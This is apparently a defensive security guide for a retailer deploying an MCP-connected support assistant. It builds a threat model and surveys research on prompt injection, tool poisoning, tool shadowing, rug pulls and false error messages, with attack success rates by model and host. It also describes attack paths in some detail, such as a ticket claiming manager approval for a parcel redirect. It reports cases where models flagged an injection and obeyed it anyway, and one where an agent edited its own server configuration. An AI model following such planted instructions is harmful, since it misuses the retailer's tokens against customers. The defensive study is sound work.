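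Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested how the number of tools shown to Claude Sonnet 4.6 affects its choice of tool. The model picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five, and 93.1% of the time when the number varied with the request and was usually smaller. The difference was larger, 60.9% against 76.8%, when the right tool was in the list but the search system had not ranked it first. This is one argument for loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them.

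Giving a model a tool it doesn't need can make its answers worse. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on 500 questions with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool was available. When the conversation already included a successful tool call, they recovered 410 of these but lost 232 others. The retailer's tests should therefore include questions that need no tool.

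Long schemas take up space that the model could use for the conversation. At PayPal, the definitions of all the company's tools would fill 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), 120 tools for managing cloud networks took more than 166,000 tokens with some of Alibaba's Qwen models. As the schemas took up more of the context, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

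Tool results add to the context too. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark built around a chemistry simulator, let three GPT models read much more of the simulator's raw output on 37 questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.5%, while its token use rose from about 155,000 to 410,000 per question. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 43.2%. With so few questions, the clearest finding is the higher token use.

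Sometimes the cause is a setting in the host. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 combinations of model and settings the same simulated office tasks and varied how many tool definitions the model saw. Going from 8 to 128 definitions lowered the success rate by 12.3 points when the list shrank to the relevant tools after the model's first correct call, and by 17.5 points when the whole list stayed in view. The extra tools closely resembled the right ones, but the system prompt included instructions for telling them apart.

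Most of this loss came from a limit of 1,024 tokens on each response. With a long list of tools, some models ran out of tokens before choosing one. The eight combinations that never reached the limit lost almost nothing. In the six that reached it most often, raising the limit sixteenfold reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. If the assistant gets worse after the retailer adds a server, raising this limit may help more than removing tools.

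Merging several tools into one shortens the tool list but can make the agent perform worse. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented the same actions through up to 32 equivalent sets of tool definitions. Merging all the functions in a domain into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across nine models, while splitting tools up did little harm. With a merged tool, the model still has to choose a function, but it does so through the tool's arguments instead of the tool list.

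### How a test can mislead

Agents do not give the same result every time, so small differences may be noise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 tasks in three identical runs, and 6 of 135 comparisons between the runs came out differently. Removing the shell, which the model uses to run commands, changed only 4 of 135. Removing its file-editing tools changed 16 in one run and 7 in a repeat. A single run of each version would have given the retailer little idea which changes mattered.

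The number of tasks the retailer needs depends on how many of them change outcome. If 15% do and the net gain is five points, McNemar's statistic reaches 3.84 only at about 230 tasks, roughly the size of the whole MCP-Universe benchmark. A test of 40 parcel enquiries could reveal a badly broken description, but not whether one sentence is worth keeping.

Details that seem irrelevant can also change the score. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of a set of computer tasks when it saw only tools relevant to the current application, and 15.5% when it saw all 158. Shuffling the tool descriptions, which had been in alphabetical order, raised the score from 20.5% to 22.7%. The retailer should keep the order fixed, or vary it in the same way for both versions.

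Results from one model may not hold for another. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), the same MCP tools helped a reasoning model in four of six domains and hurt a non-reasoning model in four. In Liu and colleagues' tests, no set of definitions was best for every model, and rewording and rearranging equivalent tools changed even GPT-6 Luna's success rate by 32 points. An MCP server normally offers every client the same definitions, whatever its model, so Microsoft recommends that developers publish which models they tested their servers with. The retailer should still repeat its own test when it changes models, especially since the studies by Hasan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025.

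Descriptions can also become tuned to the benchmark. If the retailer tries ten versions of a description on the same 200 tickets and keeps the best, part of that version's lead will be luck, and part may come from wording that fits those tickets too closely. The retailer can avoid this by choosing the version on half the tickets and measuring the gain on the other half. The second half should include recent tickets, because customers' questions change and the delivery firm may have changed its tool.

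## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could do it and what they would gain. The retailer needs one because the risk of sharing a field depends on where it ends up. A customer's postcode does little harm in a request to an honest delivery firm, but it is riskier in a log that dozens of contractors can search.

For each attacker, the retailer should write down what they control, what they know and what they want. The inventory's "who writes it" column shows which fields an attacker in that position would control, and its "who can read it" column shows what they would learn.

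### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a hostile server, such as a free address checker that a staff member adds | The server's tool definitions, instructions, results and errors | Everything the host sends to that server | Customer data, or calls to other servers' tools |
| Someone who takes over an honest server, such as the delivery firm's | The same fields, plus the systems behind the server | Past calls, and any credentials the server stores | Data from all of the firm's clients |
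| Author of content that a tool returns, such as a customer who writes a ticket | The text of the ticket | Little at first, but the assistant's reply may reveal more | A refund, someone else's parcel, other customers' data |
| Party on the path, such as a gateway operator or a thief in the log store | The messages themselves, for a gateway that decrypts them; nothing in transit, for a log store | Whatever passes through or stays in the logs | Credentials and customer details |
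| Anonymous caller who finds the ticket server on the internet | Only their own requests | Whatever the server reveals to strangers | The data and tools behind the server |

A hostile operator and someone who takes over an honest server can write the same fields, but the retailer needs different precautions against them. Checking who runs a server helps against a hostile operator. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends using servers that the service provider hosts itself, such as GitHub's own server for access to GitHub. Checking the operator doesn't help against a takeover, because the operator the retailer checked is no longer in control.

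Either attacker can also wait until the retailer has approved the server before attacking. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes, the malicious server advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists an open question about whether to treat a change after approval as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.

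The retailer should first consider attacks by customers. They already write tickets every day, so an attempt takes almost no extra effort, and the assistant has to read what they write. CoSAI cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database company, in which text in a support ticket could lead an AI tool such as Cursor to expose private tables. The tool was connected to an MCP server with direct access to the database and more privileges than it needed. The retailer's assistant also reads tickets from strangers and has access to a customer database, and it drafts replies to whoever wrote the ticket. The logs may not show anything odd afterwards. *MCP06:2025*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, warns that the resulting actions look like legitimate work by the agent.

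Logs also create a risk. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of every tool call and the identities involved, and CoSAI recommends also recording the prompt that led to the call, preferably at a central gateway. Investigators need these records, but a thief who got into them would find customers' details from all three servers in one place. The retailer should list the log store as a target in its threat model and decide who can read it and for how long.

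An anonymous caller can send requests straight to the server without tricking a model. The caller can learn what each tool does and which arguments it takes from the same tool definitions that help the assistant. The delivery firm has to guard its own server, and the retailer has to guard the ticket and customer servers. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations omit authentication. CoSAI adds that many servers listen on every network interface instead of only the local one, so a server meant for one computer may answer requests from the whole network.

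Gaire and colleagues also list insiders, who don't need a separate row because they already hold one of these positions. An engineer who can search the logs is a party on the path, and a developer who maintains the ticket server can do whatever someone who took it over could do.

### What the retailer could lose

The system prompt may contain internal rules, such as the largest refund the assistant can offer without a manager. Someone who has read it can write a more convincing injection. The retailer should assume that a determined customer will eventually see the prompt, and keep passwords and tokens out of it.

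The conversation holds names, addresses, complaints and whatever the tools have returned so far. Of the five assets, it is the one an honest mistake is most likely to expose.

Credentials normally stay in the client, where the model can't read them. An attacker can still use a token without seeing it, by getting the model to make a call that the token allows, so the token's scopes matter as much as its secrecy. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority for someone else a "confused deputy".

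Tool configuration covers which servers the host connects to, which calls run without confirmation, and which commands start any local servers. Reading it helps an attacker plan, while changing it can give them new tools or even control of a computer.

The actions are what the assistant can do, such as redirecting a parcel, changing an address, issuing a refund or sending a reply. Some are hard to reverse. A parcel delivered to a thief's address is gone, but if a reply gives the wrong delivery date, the retailer can usually correct it.

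### Drawing the paths

The next step is to work out how each attacker could reach each asset.

| Attacker | System prompt | Conversation | Credentials and scopes | Tool configuration | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | Asks for it in an argument's description | Receives what the model copies into arguments | Holds the token for its own server; uses others through the model | Sees the client's name and capabilities; may ask the model for more | Tells the model to call another server's tool |
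| Someone who takes over the delivery firm's server | Same as a hostile operator | Same, plus records of earlier calls | Same, plus credentials the server stores | Changes definitions that the retailer has approved | Same, plus redirecting parcels directly |
| Customer who writes a ticket | Asks the model to quote it in the reply | Asks for other customers' details in the reply | Uses them through the model | Asks for a list of tools; changes settings if the agent can edit them | Persuades the model to redirect a parcel or issue a refund |
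| Gateway operator or log thief | Reads it if the host's requests to the model pass through or enter the logs | Reads arguments and results | Takes tokens from decrypted traffic or careless logs | Reads tool lists and request metadata | A gateway can alter calls; a log thief can only use what the logs reveal |
| Anonymous caller | No direct path | No direct path, but can reach stored tickets | Uses the server's own access to the database | Reads the tool list | Calls tools directly |

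Each cell should become a sentence that someone can test. For example, "A customer writes in a ticket that a manager has approved a new address, and the assistant redirects another customer's parcel there." This attack succeeds only if the ticket enters the model's context, the model treats the claim as true, the token allows redirection, and no person stops the call. The retailer can prevent the attack by removing any one of these conditions. Taking the redirection scope off the token is the most dependable way, because it works even when the model treats the claim as true.

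Some cells describe attacks that are weaker than they first appear. A hostile address checker can put a request for the system prompt in its schema, but the model may refuse, or the host may show the arguments to an employee before sending them. The retailer should still record the attack path and measure how often it works with its own model and host.

### How the published schemes compare

Several organisations have published lists of MCP threats, which the retailer can use to find gaps in its table.

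| Scheme | How it sorts threats | Treatment of over-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, January 2026 | By weakness, in 12 categories | Splits it between access control and data protection |
| Gaire and colleagues, 2025 | By whether harm comes from an attack or from unintended behaviour | Includes accidental leaks into the model's context or logs |
| OWASP MCP Top 10, beta version | Ten risks | Names it as a risk, for leaks between tasks, users or agents |
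| NSA, May 2026 | By weakness in design and practice | Warns that clients may share information freely with several servers |

CoSAI's paper is the most detailed of these. It lists 34 threats, of which seven are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 are conventional, such as stolen tokens and command injection. A team that thinks only about prompt injection could easily neglect the conventional threats, which make up more than half the list. The paper matches each category to controls, but it sorts threats by weakness, so the retailer can't learn from it which attacker is likely to exploit each weakness. Some threats have different numbers in different parts of the paper, so it is safer to cite them by name.

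Gaire and colleagues' distinction between security and safety is useful for leaks that nobody planned. Their example is a tool with overly broad scopes that brings sensitive data into the context or the logs. No attacker is involved, but customers still lose some privacy.

OWASP lists "Context Injection & Over-Sharing" as the last of its ten risks. The entry covers context that is shared, persistent or too loosely limited, so that one user's or agent's information reaches another. Microsoft's *MCP10* illustrates this with a software company whose server confuses two customers' sessions and returns one company's sales data to the other. A similar flaw at Asana, which makes project management software, exposed data across organisations in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 of them, according to CoSAI.

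But the retailer also over-shares in another way when it sends the delivery firm a customer's full complaint along with the tracking number. The connection works as designed, the data reach the intended recipient, and the recipient may be honest. The NSA comes closest to covering this case. It points out that information a client shares freely can reach several servers that have no connection to each other. It also suggests grouping tools and data into zones by sensitivity, so that a public weather service, for example, never handles customer records. The retailer should add its own entry to the threat model for an honest server that receives more than it needs.

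All four schemes are older than the July 2026 revision. CoSAI analysed the June and November 2025 revisions, which still had sessions, and lists session hijacking as a threat. For the new protocol, the retailer needs an entry for handles instead, because they now pass through the model's context. A malicious tool description could cause the model to send a claim handle to another server. The harm depends on whether the delivery firm checks the caller's identity as well as the handle. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to companies' endpoints and developers.

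Organisations that already use STRIDE, a scheme for classifying threats such as spoofing and tampering, can start from the *MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy* (2026), which maps its MCP threats to STRIDE and to two OWASP lists. It presents attacks that work through meaning, such as poisoned tool descriptions, as a gap in earlier work, though this applies less to CoSAI's paper, which covers both tool poisoning and prompt injection.

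### Who is responsible for commands that start local servers

In April 2026 a security company and Anthropic disagreed about how much protection MCP itself should provide. The dispute concerned stdio, the protocol's transport for local servers. With stdio, the host gives the MCP development kit a command, which the kit runs to start the server as a program on the host's computer. The host then exchanges messages with the server through the program's input and output.

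OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in the design. The development kit runs the command even if it does not start an MCP server, and returns an error only afterwards. OX noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool with a form where users could enter the command. Anyone who could reach that form could run any program on the machine. OX then ran commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects.

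OX asked Anthropic to change the development kits, and Anthropic declined because the behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as saying that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also holds developers responsible for checking the input they pass on. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

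OX Security's best argument is that so many separate teams made the same mistake. If dozens of projects pass a stranger's text to a command, the interface probably invites the error, and carelessness isn't enough to explain it. A developer who calls a function to connect to a server may not realise that it can run any command, and nothing in the development kit warns them. The maintainers could fix this once for everyone instead of leaving thousands of developers to discover it separately. OX suggested that developers register a fixed list of commands for users to choose from, or that the kit require an explicit setting before it runs arbitrary ones.

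The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the function exists to start programs. Every local server starts with a command, and the development kit can't determine whether that command came from a careful administrator or a stranger on the internet. Only the application's developer knows. Checking the command would not make the server safe either, because a malicious program can start normally and do harm later. The project's security policy, as summarised on the Model Context Protocol website, makes the related point that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Filters are also easy to get wrong. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got past this in one step.

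Anthropic's point about permission works best for code editors, where the person who approves a new server usually owns the computer. OX listed five coding tools as vulnerable, and all but Windsurf needed some action by the user. Windsurf's agent could edit its own MCP configuration, so instructions from a malicious website led it to add a server, whose command then ran without the user's approval. The permission argument also fails for web services, where the person who enters the command may be a stranger and the owner of the machine never sees a request for approval.

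Of OX's two remedies, the explicit setting might not help much. In OX's example it appears even on the call that starts a developer's own program, so developers could include it by habit. The fixed list would prevent the error at services like GPT Researcher, because users could no longer supply their own commands. It would suit code editors less well, since people use them to add servers that the editor's makers have never heard of. For editors, a better safeguard is to stop the agent from changing its own configuration and to show the user the exact command before it runs.

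Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since OX sells products that detect the problem and a design flaw would reflect badly on Anthropic, which created MCP. On the evidence, the developers who passed strangers' input to the function made the immediate mistake, but the development kit could have made that mistake much harder. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, so a careful implementer can prevent the attack. The MCP project's security group lists process isolation for local servers among its open topics.

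The retailer doesn't have to settle the argument. The delivery firm's server is remote, so connecting to it does not start a program on the retailer's computers. For any local server, the retailer should assume that whoever can change the command that starts it can run any program with the host's privileges. The configuration file containing that command therefore needs the same protection as an administrator's password, and the assistant should not be able to write to it.

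### Common mistakes

Marking a whole server as trusted or untrusted, as many teams do, is too coarse because one response can contain text that needs different treatment. The retailer can believe the delivery firm about where a parcel is, because the firm knows and an occasional error does little harm. It should be more careful with the firm's annotation that a tool only reads data, since a host might use that to skip confirmation. Delivery notes in the same response may come from the sender or the recipient, whom neither company has checked. For each field, the retailer should decide which actions the host may take based on it. For example, the host might show the delivery notes to staff but never call another server because of them.

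Another mistake is to assume that a confirmation prompt ends an attack path. CoSAI lists approval fatigue as a threat because people who see too many requests start to accept them without reading. An employee who approves dozens of parcel look-ups a day may well approve a redirection too. The retailer could let the look-ups run automatically and ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to reverse.

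Teams also tend to write the threat model once, when they first connect a server. A new scope on the delivery firm's token, a fourth server, or a switch to auto-run could turn a harmless cell in the table into a serious one. Whoever approves such a change should update the affected row before approving it.

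## Testing whether a tool definition can misdirect the agent

The retailer's threat model lists possible attacks but not how often they would work. Researchers have measured success rates for attacks through tool definitions that range from under 1% to over 70%, depending on the model, the host and the wording of the attack. None of these rates applies directly to the retailer's assistant, so the retailer also needs its own test.

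### How a tool can do harm when nobody calls it

Suppose an employee adds a free address checker to the assistant, and the checker's operator is hostile. The checker's tool definition describes a real address check but also contains an instruction about redirecting parcels. The host gives this definition to the model along with the others.

A customer then asks for a parcel to go to their office. The model correctly picks the delivery firm's `redirect_parcel` tool. But the checker's instruction is also in the context, and if the model treats it as a rule for using `redirect_parcel`, it fills in an address that the attacker chose. The host sends the call through the right client with the retailer's own token, so the delivery firm sees an ordinary request.

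The model never called the address checker, whose server only described the tool. The host kept the two server connections separate, but both tool definitions ended up in the same context. Li and Gao call this attack tool shadowing, and it succeeded in most of their tests on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline.

In the simpler form of tool poisoning, the model calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description leads it to do something else first, such as read a private file and pass on the contents. The server can also claim that the call failed because information was missing and put the instruction in the error message.

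### Four hosts and three models in 2025

Li and Gao tested both forms on four hosts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three types of attack. One misused the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader. Another extracted the host's request to the model, including the system prompt and the conversation. The third misused tools from other servers, which act with the user's credentials.

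The table shows the percentage of runs in which each attack succeeded. The first number in each cell is for an instruction in the tool's description, and the second is for one in an error message.

| Host and model | Built-in tools | Request contents | Other servers' tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 80 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 60 / 0 |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 80 |
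| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 |
| Windsurf, GPT-4o | 20 / 80 | 20 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Windsurf, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Windsurf, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 20 / 80 |
| Cline, GPT-4o | 40 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 60 |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
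| Cline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Each number comes from five runs, so a single run changes it by 20 percentage points. An attack with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty. The totals across all pairs are more reliable. Descriptions succeeded in 113 of 150 runs and error messages in 132 of 150.

Tool descriptions misdirected GPT-4o in 40% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98%. GPT-4o often ignored the instruction or failed to respond to it, which may reflect weaker ability as much as caution. Gemini sometimes flagged an instruction as abnormal in its visible reasoning but still followed it.

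The last column matters most for the retailer, because redirecting a parcel means misusing another server's tool. Those attacks succeeded least often, but they still worked in 60% of runs when made through tool descriptions.

### What the hosts failed to check

A host could stop some of these attacks by checking the model's output before acting on it. None of the four hosts detected deleted tools, and only Claude Desktop ever checked the arguments. It sometimes blocked a call and showed a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy, but in other cases it showed the message and made the call anyway.

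Cursor could also call the wrong tool when two servers offered tools with the same name. It always called the one from the server listed first in its configuration, even if the model had picked the other. A hostile server could take over calls this way without misleading the model. Li and Gao reported the problem to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts with four poisoned tools in November 2025. The tools tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a remote script. Of the 28 pairs of host and attack, 16 were safe, seven were partly safe and five were unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were in Cursor and one was in Cline. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool definitions.

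Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because most of their hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the results still differed. Their evidence is thin because they report one verdict per pair, and Cursor, the worst performer, ran with its default selection of models. They also attribute several of the safe results to refusals by the model.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the same 18 models through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to the model. Nine of these 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Rates varied far more between models, from 0.4% to 49.7%.

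The exceptions came from details that the frameworks' designers had not intended as defences. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which 14 of the 45 attack scenarios used. AG2's was 4.6% because the way it runs tools rarely completed the last step of an attack. The framework still mattered for some models; Llama 4 Maverick's rate, for example, varied by 36.5 points across the nine similar setups. The retailer should therefore test its own combination of host and model, but it will probably gain more by changing the model.

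### Two larger benchmarks

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MCPTox* benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to each server's list and created 1,348 test cases in which the harmful action always used one of the server's legitimate tools. An attack counted as a success only if the model called that legitimate tool as the attacker wanted, and as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself.

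Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, with the highest rates for o1-mini (72.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%). Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user had asked for, like the redirected parcel, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the model call an extra tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's apparent function and 26.7% when they asked for something else. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call itself matches what the user wanted.

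Models almost never recognised the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. The four sizes of Qwen3 were 22 to 35 points more vulnerable with their reasoning mode switched on.

MCPTox only checks which call the model asks for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran real tools and checked what had changed afterwards, for example whether a file's contents were different. They combined 65 user tasks with 405 attack tools to make 2,000 test cases covering 12 types of attack, and they tested ten models. The average success rate was 40.35%, and the most vulnerable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a rate of 60.94%. (The paper's introduction gives a peak of 75.83%, which does not match its table of results.)

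Three of the 12 types show how much the position of the malicious text matters:

| Model | Instruction in a description | Instruction in a false error message | Result that impersonates the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 85.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 64.9% | 91.8% |
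| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 39.2% | 45.7% |

On average, false error messages worked better than descriptions, which agrees with Li and Gao. But GPT-5 almost never followed an instruction in an error message and followed nearly half of those in descriptions. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. A retailer that tested only descriptions could choose GPT-4o mini as the safer model and then find that it obeyed almost any text in a tool's result. (The most successful attack of all, at 76.5%, was a tool that simply asked for information it didn't need, which concerns disclosure more than misdirection.)

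Combining several channels does not always make an attack stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks that paired an instruction in a description with a result impersonating the user succeeded 56.1% of the time, more than either did alone. In Hao and Tan's *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), however, attacks with several parts succeeded in 27.3% of runs and single attacks in 36.5%. Hao and Tan used four older OpenAI models and suggest that longer attacks fail more often because the model has to complete more steps. The retailer should test simple attacks before complicated ones.

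### What changed with the models of 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026. They connected each agent to a harmless server and a hostile one, planted a fake secret in its workspace, and set up a web address that recorded any attempt to send data there. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9%) succeeded.

Most of these successes were calls directed at the attacker that sent no data out, partly because many of the hostile server's tools only logged the call. The agent contacted the recording address in 742 cases and delivered the secret in 255 of them.

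| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The best models have become much harder to misdirect. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), mentioning the poisoned description each time, whereas the best model in MCPTox refused in fewer than 3% of cases. In 2025, Zhang et al. and MCPTox both concluded that more capable models were easier to attack because they were better at following instructions. This no longer holds for Anthropic's models, the three newest of which were far safer than their predecessors, but it still holds for Mistral's, whose newer large model was twice as vulnerable as the older one.

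In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

Failure rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 failed 70.9% of the MCPTox cases and 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's. One possible reason is that Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model did its normal tasks, so a model that seldom uses tools successfully would look safe. They also note that all their attacks came from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training. An attacker who adapts to a particular model could succeed more often.

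Some attacks work almost as well on newer models as on older ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related protocol, which lets web pages offer tools to agents, on two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Of the five attacks that relied on how a description presented a tool, three had success rates 13 to 18 points lower on the newer models, one stayed at 36% and one never worked on either group. The two attacks that relied only on a malicious tool being available succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models. A model that distrusts strange instructions may still call a tool that appears to do what the user wants.

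### Whether longer definitions make attacks easier

Fuller descriptions seemed to help agents complete more tasks in Hasan and colleagues' tests, so it would matter if they also made attacks easier. None of these studies isolates the effect of description length on attack success. Isolating it would require an experiment that put the same malicious instruction in short and long versions of the same definition and kept everything else fixed.

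A longer description could help or hinder an attacker, because it makes an instruction easier to hide from a human reviewer but the model may pay less attention to it. More free-text fields also give the attacker more places to write. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, malicious text in annotations worked 24.3% of the time, almost as often as poisoned descriptions (27.2%).

The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues, who found that adding wording that demanded attention raised average attack success by only 2.0 to 2.6 points. One version sharply reduced success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether the instruction fitted the situation mattered much more. When they put generic commands from an older benchmark into tool descriptions, the commands almost never worked. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, followed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for MCPTox. Attackers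 evidently don't need long descriptions, since only two of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios had one longer than 500 characters.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, the retailer should not shorten useful descriptions in the hope of making them safer. Leaving out servers it doesn't need is a better way to reduce the attacker's opportunities.

### How an approved definition turns hostile

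In what security researchers call a rug pull, a server changes its definitions after a user has approved them. Li and Gao found that hosts fetch a server's latest definitions when a user restarts the host or re-enables the server, and that none of them checks the new text. Local servers can change even more easily, because many start with a command that downloads the newest version of a package each time. Whoever controls the package can therefore change the definitions on every user's computer.

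An attacker can also take over a server that its developer has abandoned. Many people find MCP servers through registries, some of which only link to code on GitHub. If a developer deletes their GitHub account, anyone can register the name after 90 days and publish new code at the old address. If an attacker does this, the registry's old entry will link to the attacker's code.

Li and Gao collected servers from six registries in mid-2025. In the four that only list links, they found 1,379 dead links. Of these, 212 pointed to accounts that an outsider could register. Another 304 links still worked because GitHub redirected them from a developer's old account name to a new one. An outsider could claim the old name, which would end the redirection and send users to the outsider's code.

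These 516 entries made up about 1% of the 52,539 in the four registries. Li and Gao counted opportunities for takeovers and did not report any actual takeovers. Still, an employee who picks a free address checker from a registry has no easy way to tell that its original author has left.

The retailer can avoid this risk with local servers by installing them from a fixed version that it has copied and reviewed. A remote server, like the delivery firm's, runs on someone else's machines, so the retailer can only watch for changes in what the server sends.

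### Scanning definitions for suspicious text

Several researchers have tried to detect poisoned definitions automatically before a model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instructions to use other tools or visit web addresses, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, or 44%. It missed attacks that arrived outside the description and some that were worded as company policy or written in another language.

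The scanner also flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions, or 7.2%. At that rate, the retailer would get roughly four false alarms if its three servers have about 19 tools each. Six of the nine came from descriptions that named a related tool. One description, for example, recommended a better tool for reading text files. Good descriptions often name related tools, so a retailer that improves its definitions may see more false alarms. Checking length added no detections and caused the other three false alarms. The length limit would probably also flag many of the descriptions with security guidance in Shi and colleagues' survey.

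Li and Gao had similar trouble with MCPInspect, a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels. It found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions across the four registries, but most were demonstrations that researchers or teachers had published. Five came from developers who had told the model to call another tool for a harmless purpose, such as marking an email as handled after reading it.

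Poisoned definitions may therefore be rare, though estimates differ. An earlier survey by Hasan and colleagues catalogued 1,899 servers and reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, but *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that this rate comes from a random sample of 83 servers, or four or five cases. If poisoning is rarer, a larger share of a scanner's alarms will be false.

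Hao and Tan checked tool definitions for careless design, such as policy hidden in a description or a recipient field that accepts any address. Their check found all 12 real faults but also flagged nine of the 12 cases that had none. After they hardened the servers in three workflows, a separate code scanner found no faults in any of them. Attacks then succeeded less often on the email and cryptocurrency servers, but the success rate on the document server rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. They ran only 36 tests per workflow, so the rise may be chance, but a clean scan doesn't prove that an attack will fail.

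Zhang and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter, a small model trained to detect risky tool calls. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.

Scanning is worth doing because it takes little effort and catches the most direct attacks. But it missed more than half of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, so the retailer should use it to decide which definitions a person reads first, and never to approve a definition automatically.

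### Pinning definitions and asking again after a change

Pinning means storing an approved tool definition and accepting only that version. When someone approves the server, the client computes a hash of each definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Each time the client fetches the list of tools, it computes the hashes again and refuses any definition that doesn't match until a person has reviewed it.

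None of the 12 setups that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this. They request the tool list at most once per session, so a client has to keep the hashes between sessions to detect a change. The retailer would probably have to add pinning itself, in its own client or in a gateway that all its connections pass through.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP development kit, who declined to change it. The maintainers argued that protection should come from reviewing tool calls in the host, not from a change notification that the attacker controls. They are right about the notification, since a hostile server can withhold it, but a client that compares the lists itself doesn't need it. Approval fatigue also weakens the protection from reviewing calls, so the retailer should both compare the lists and review calls.

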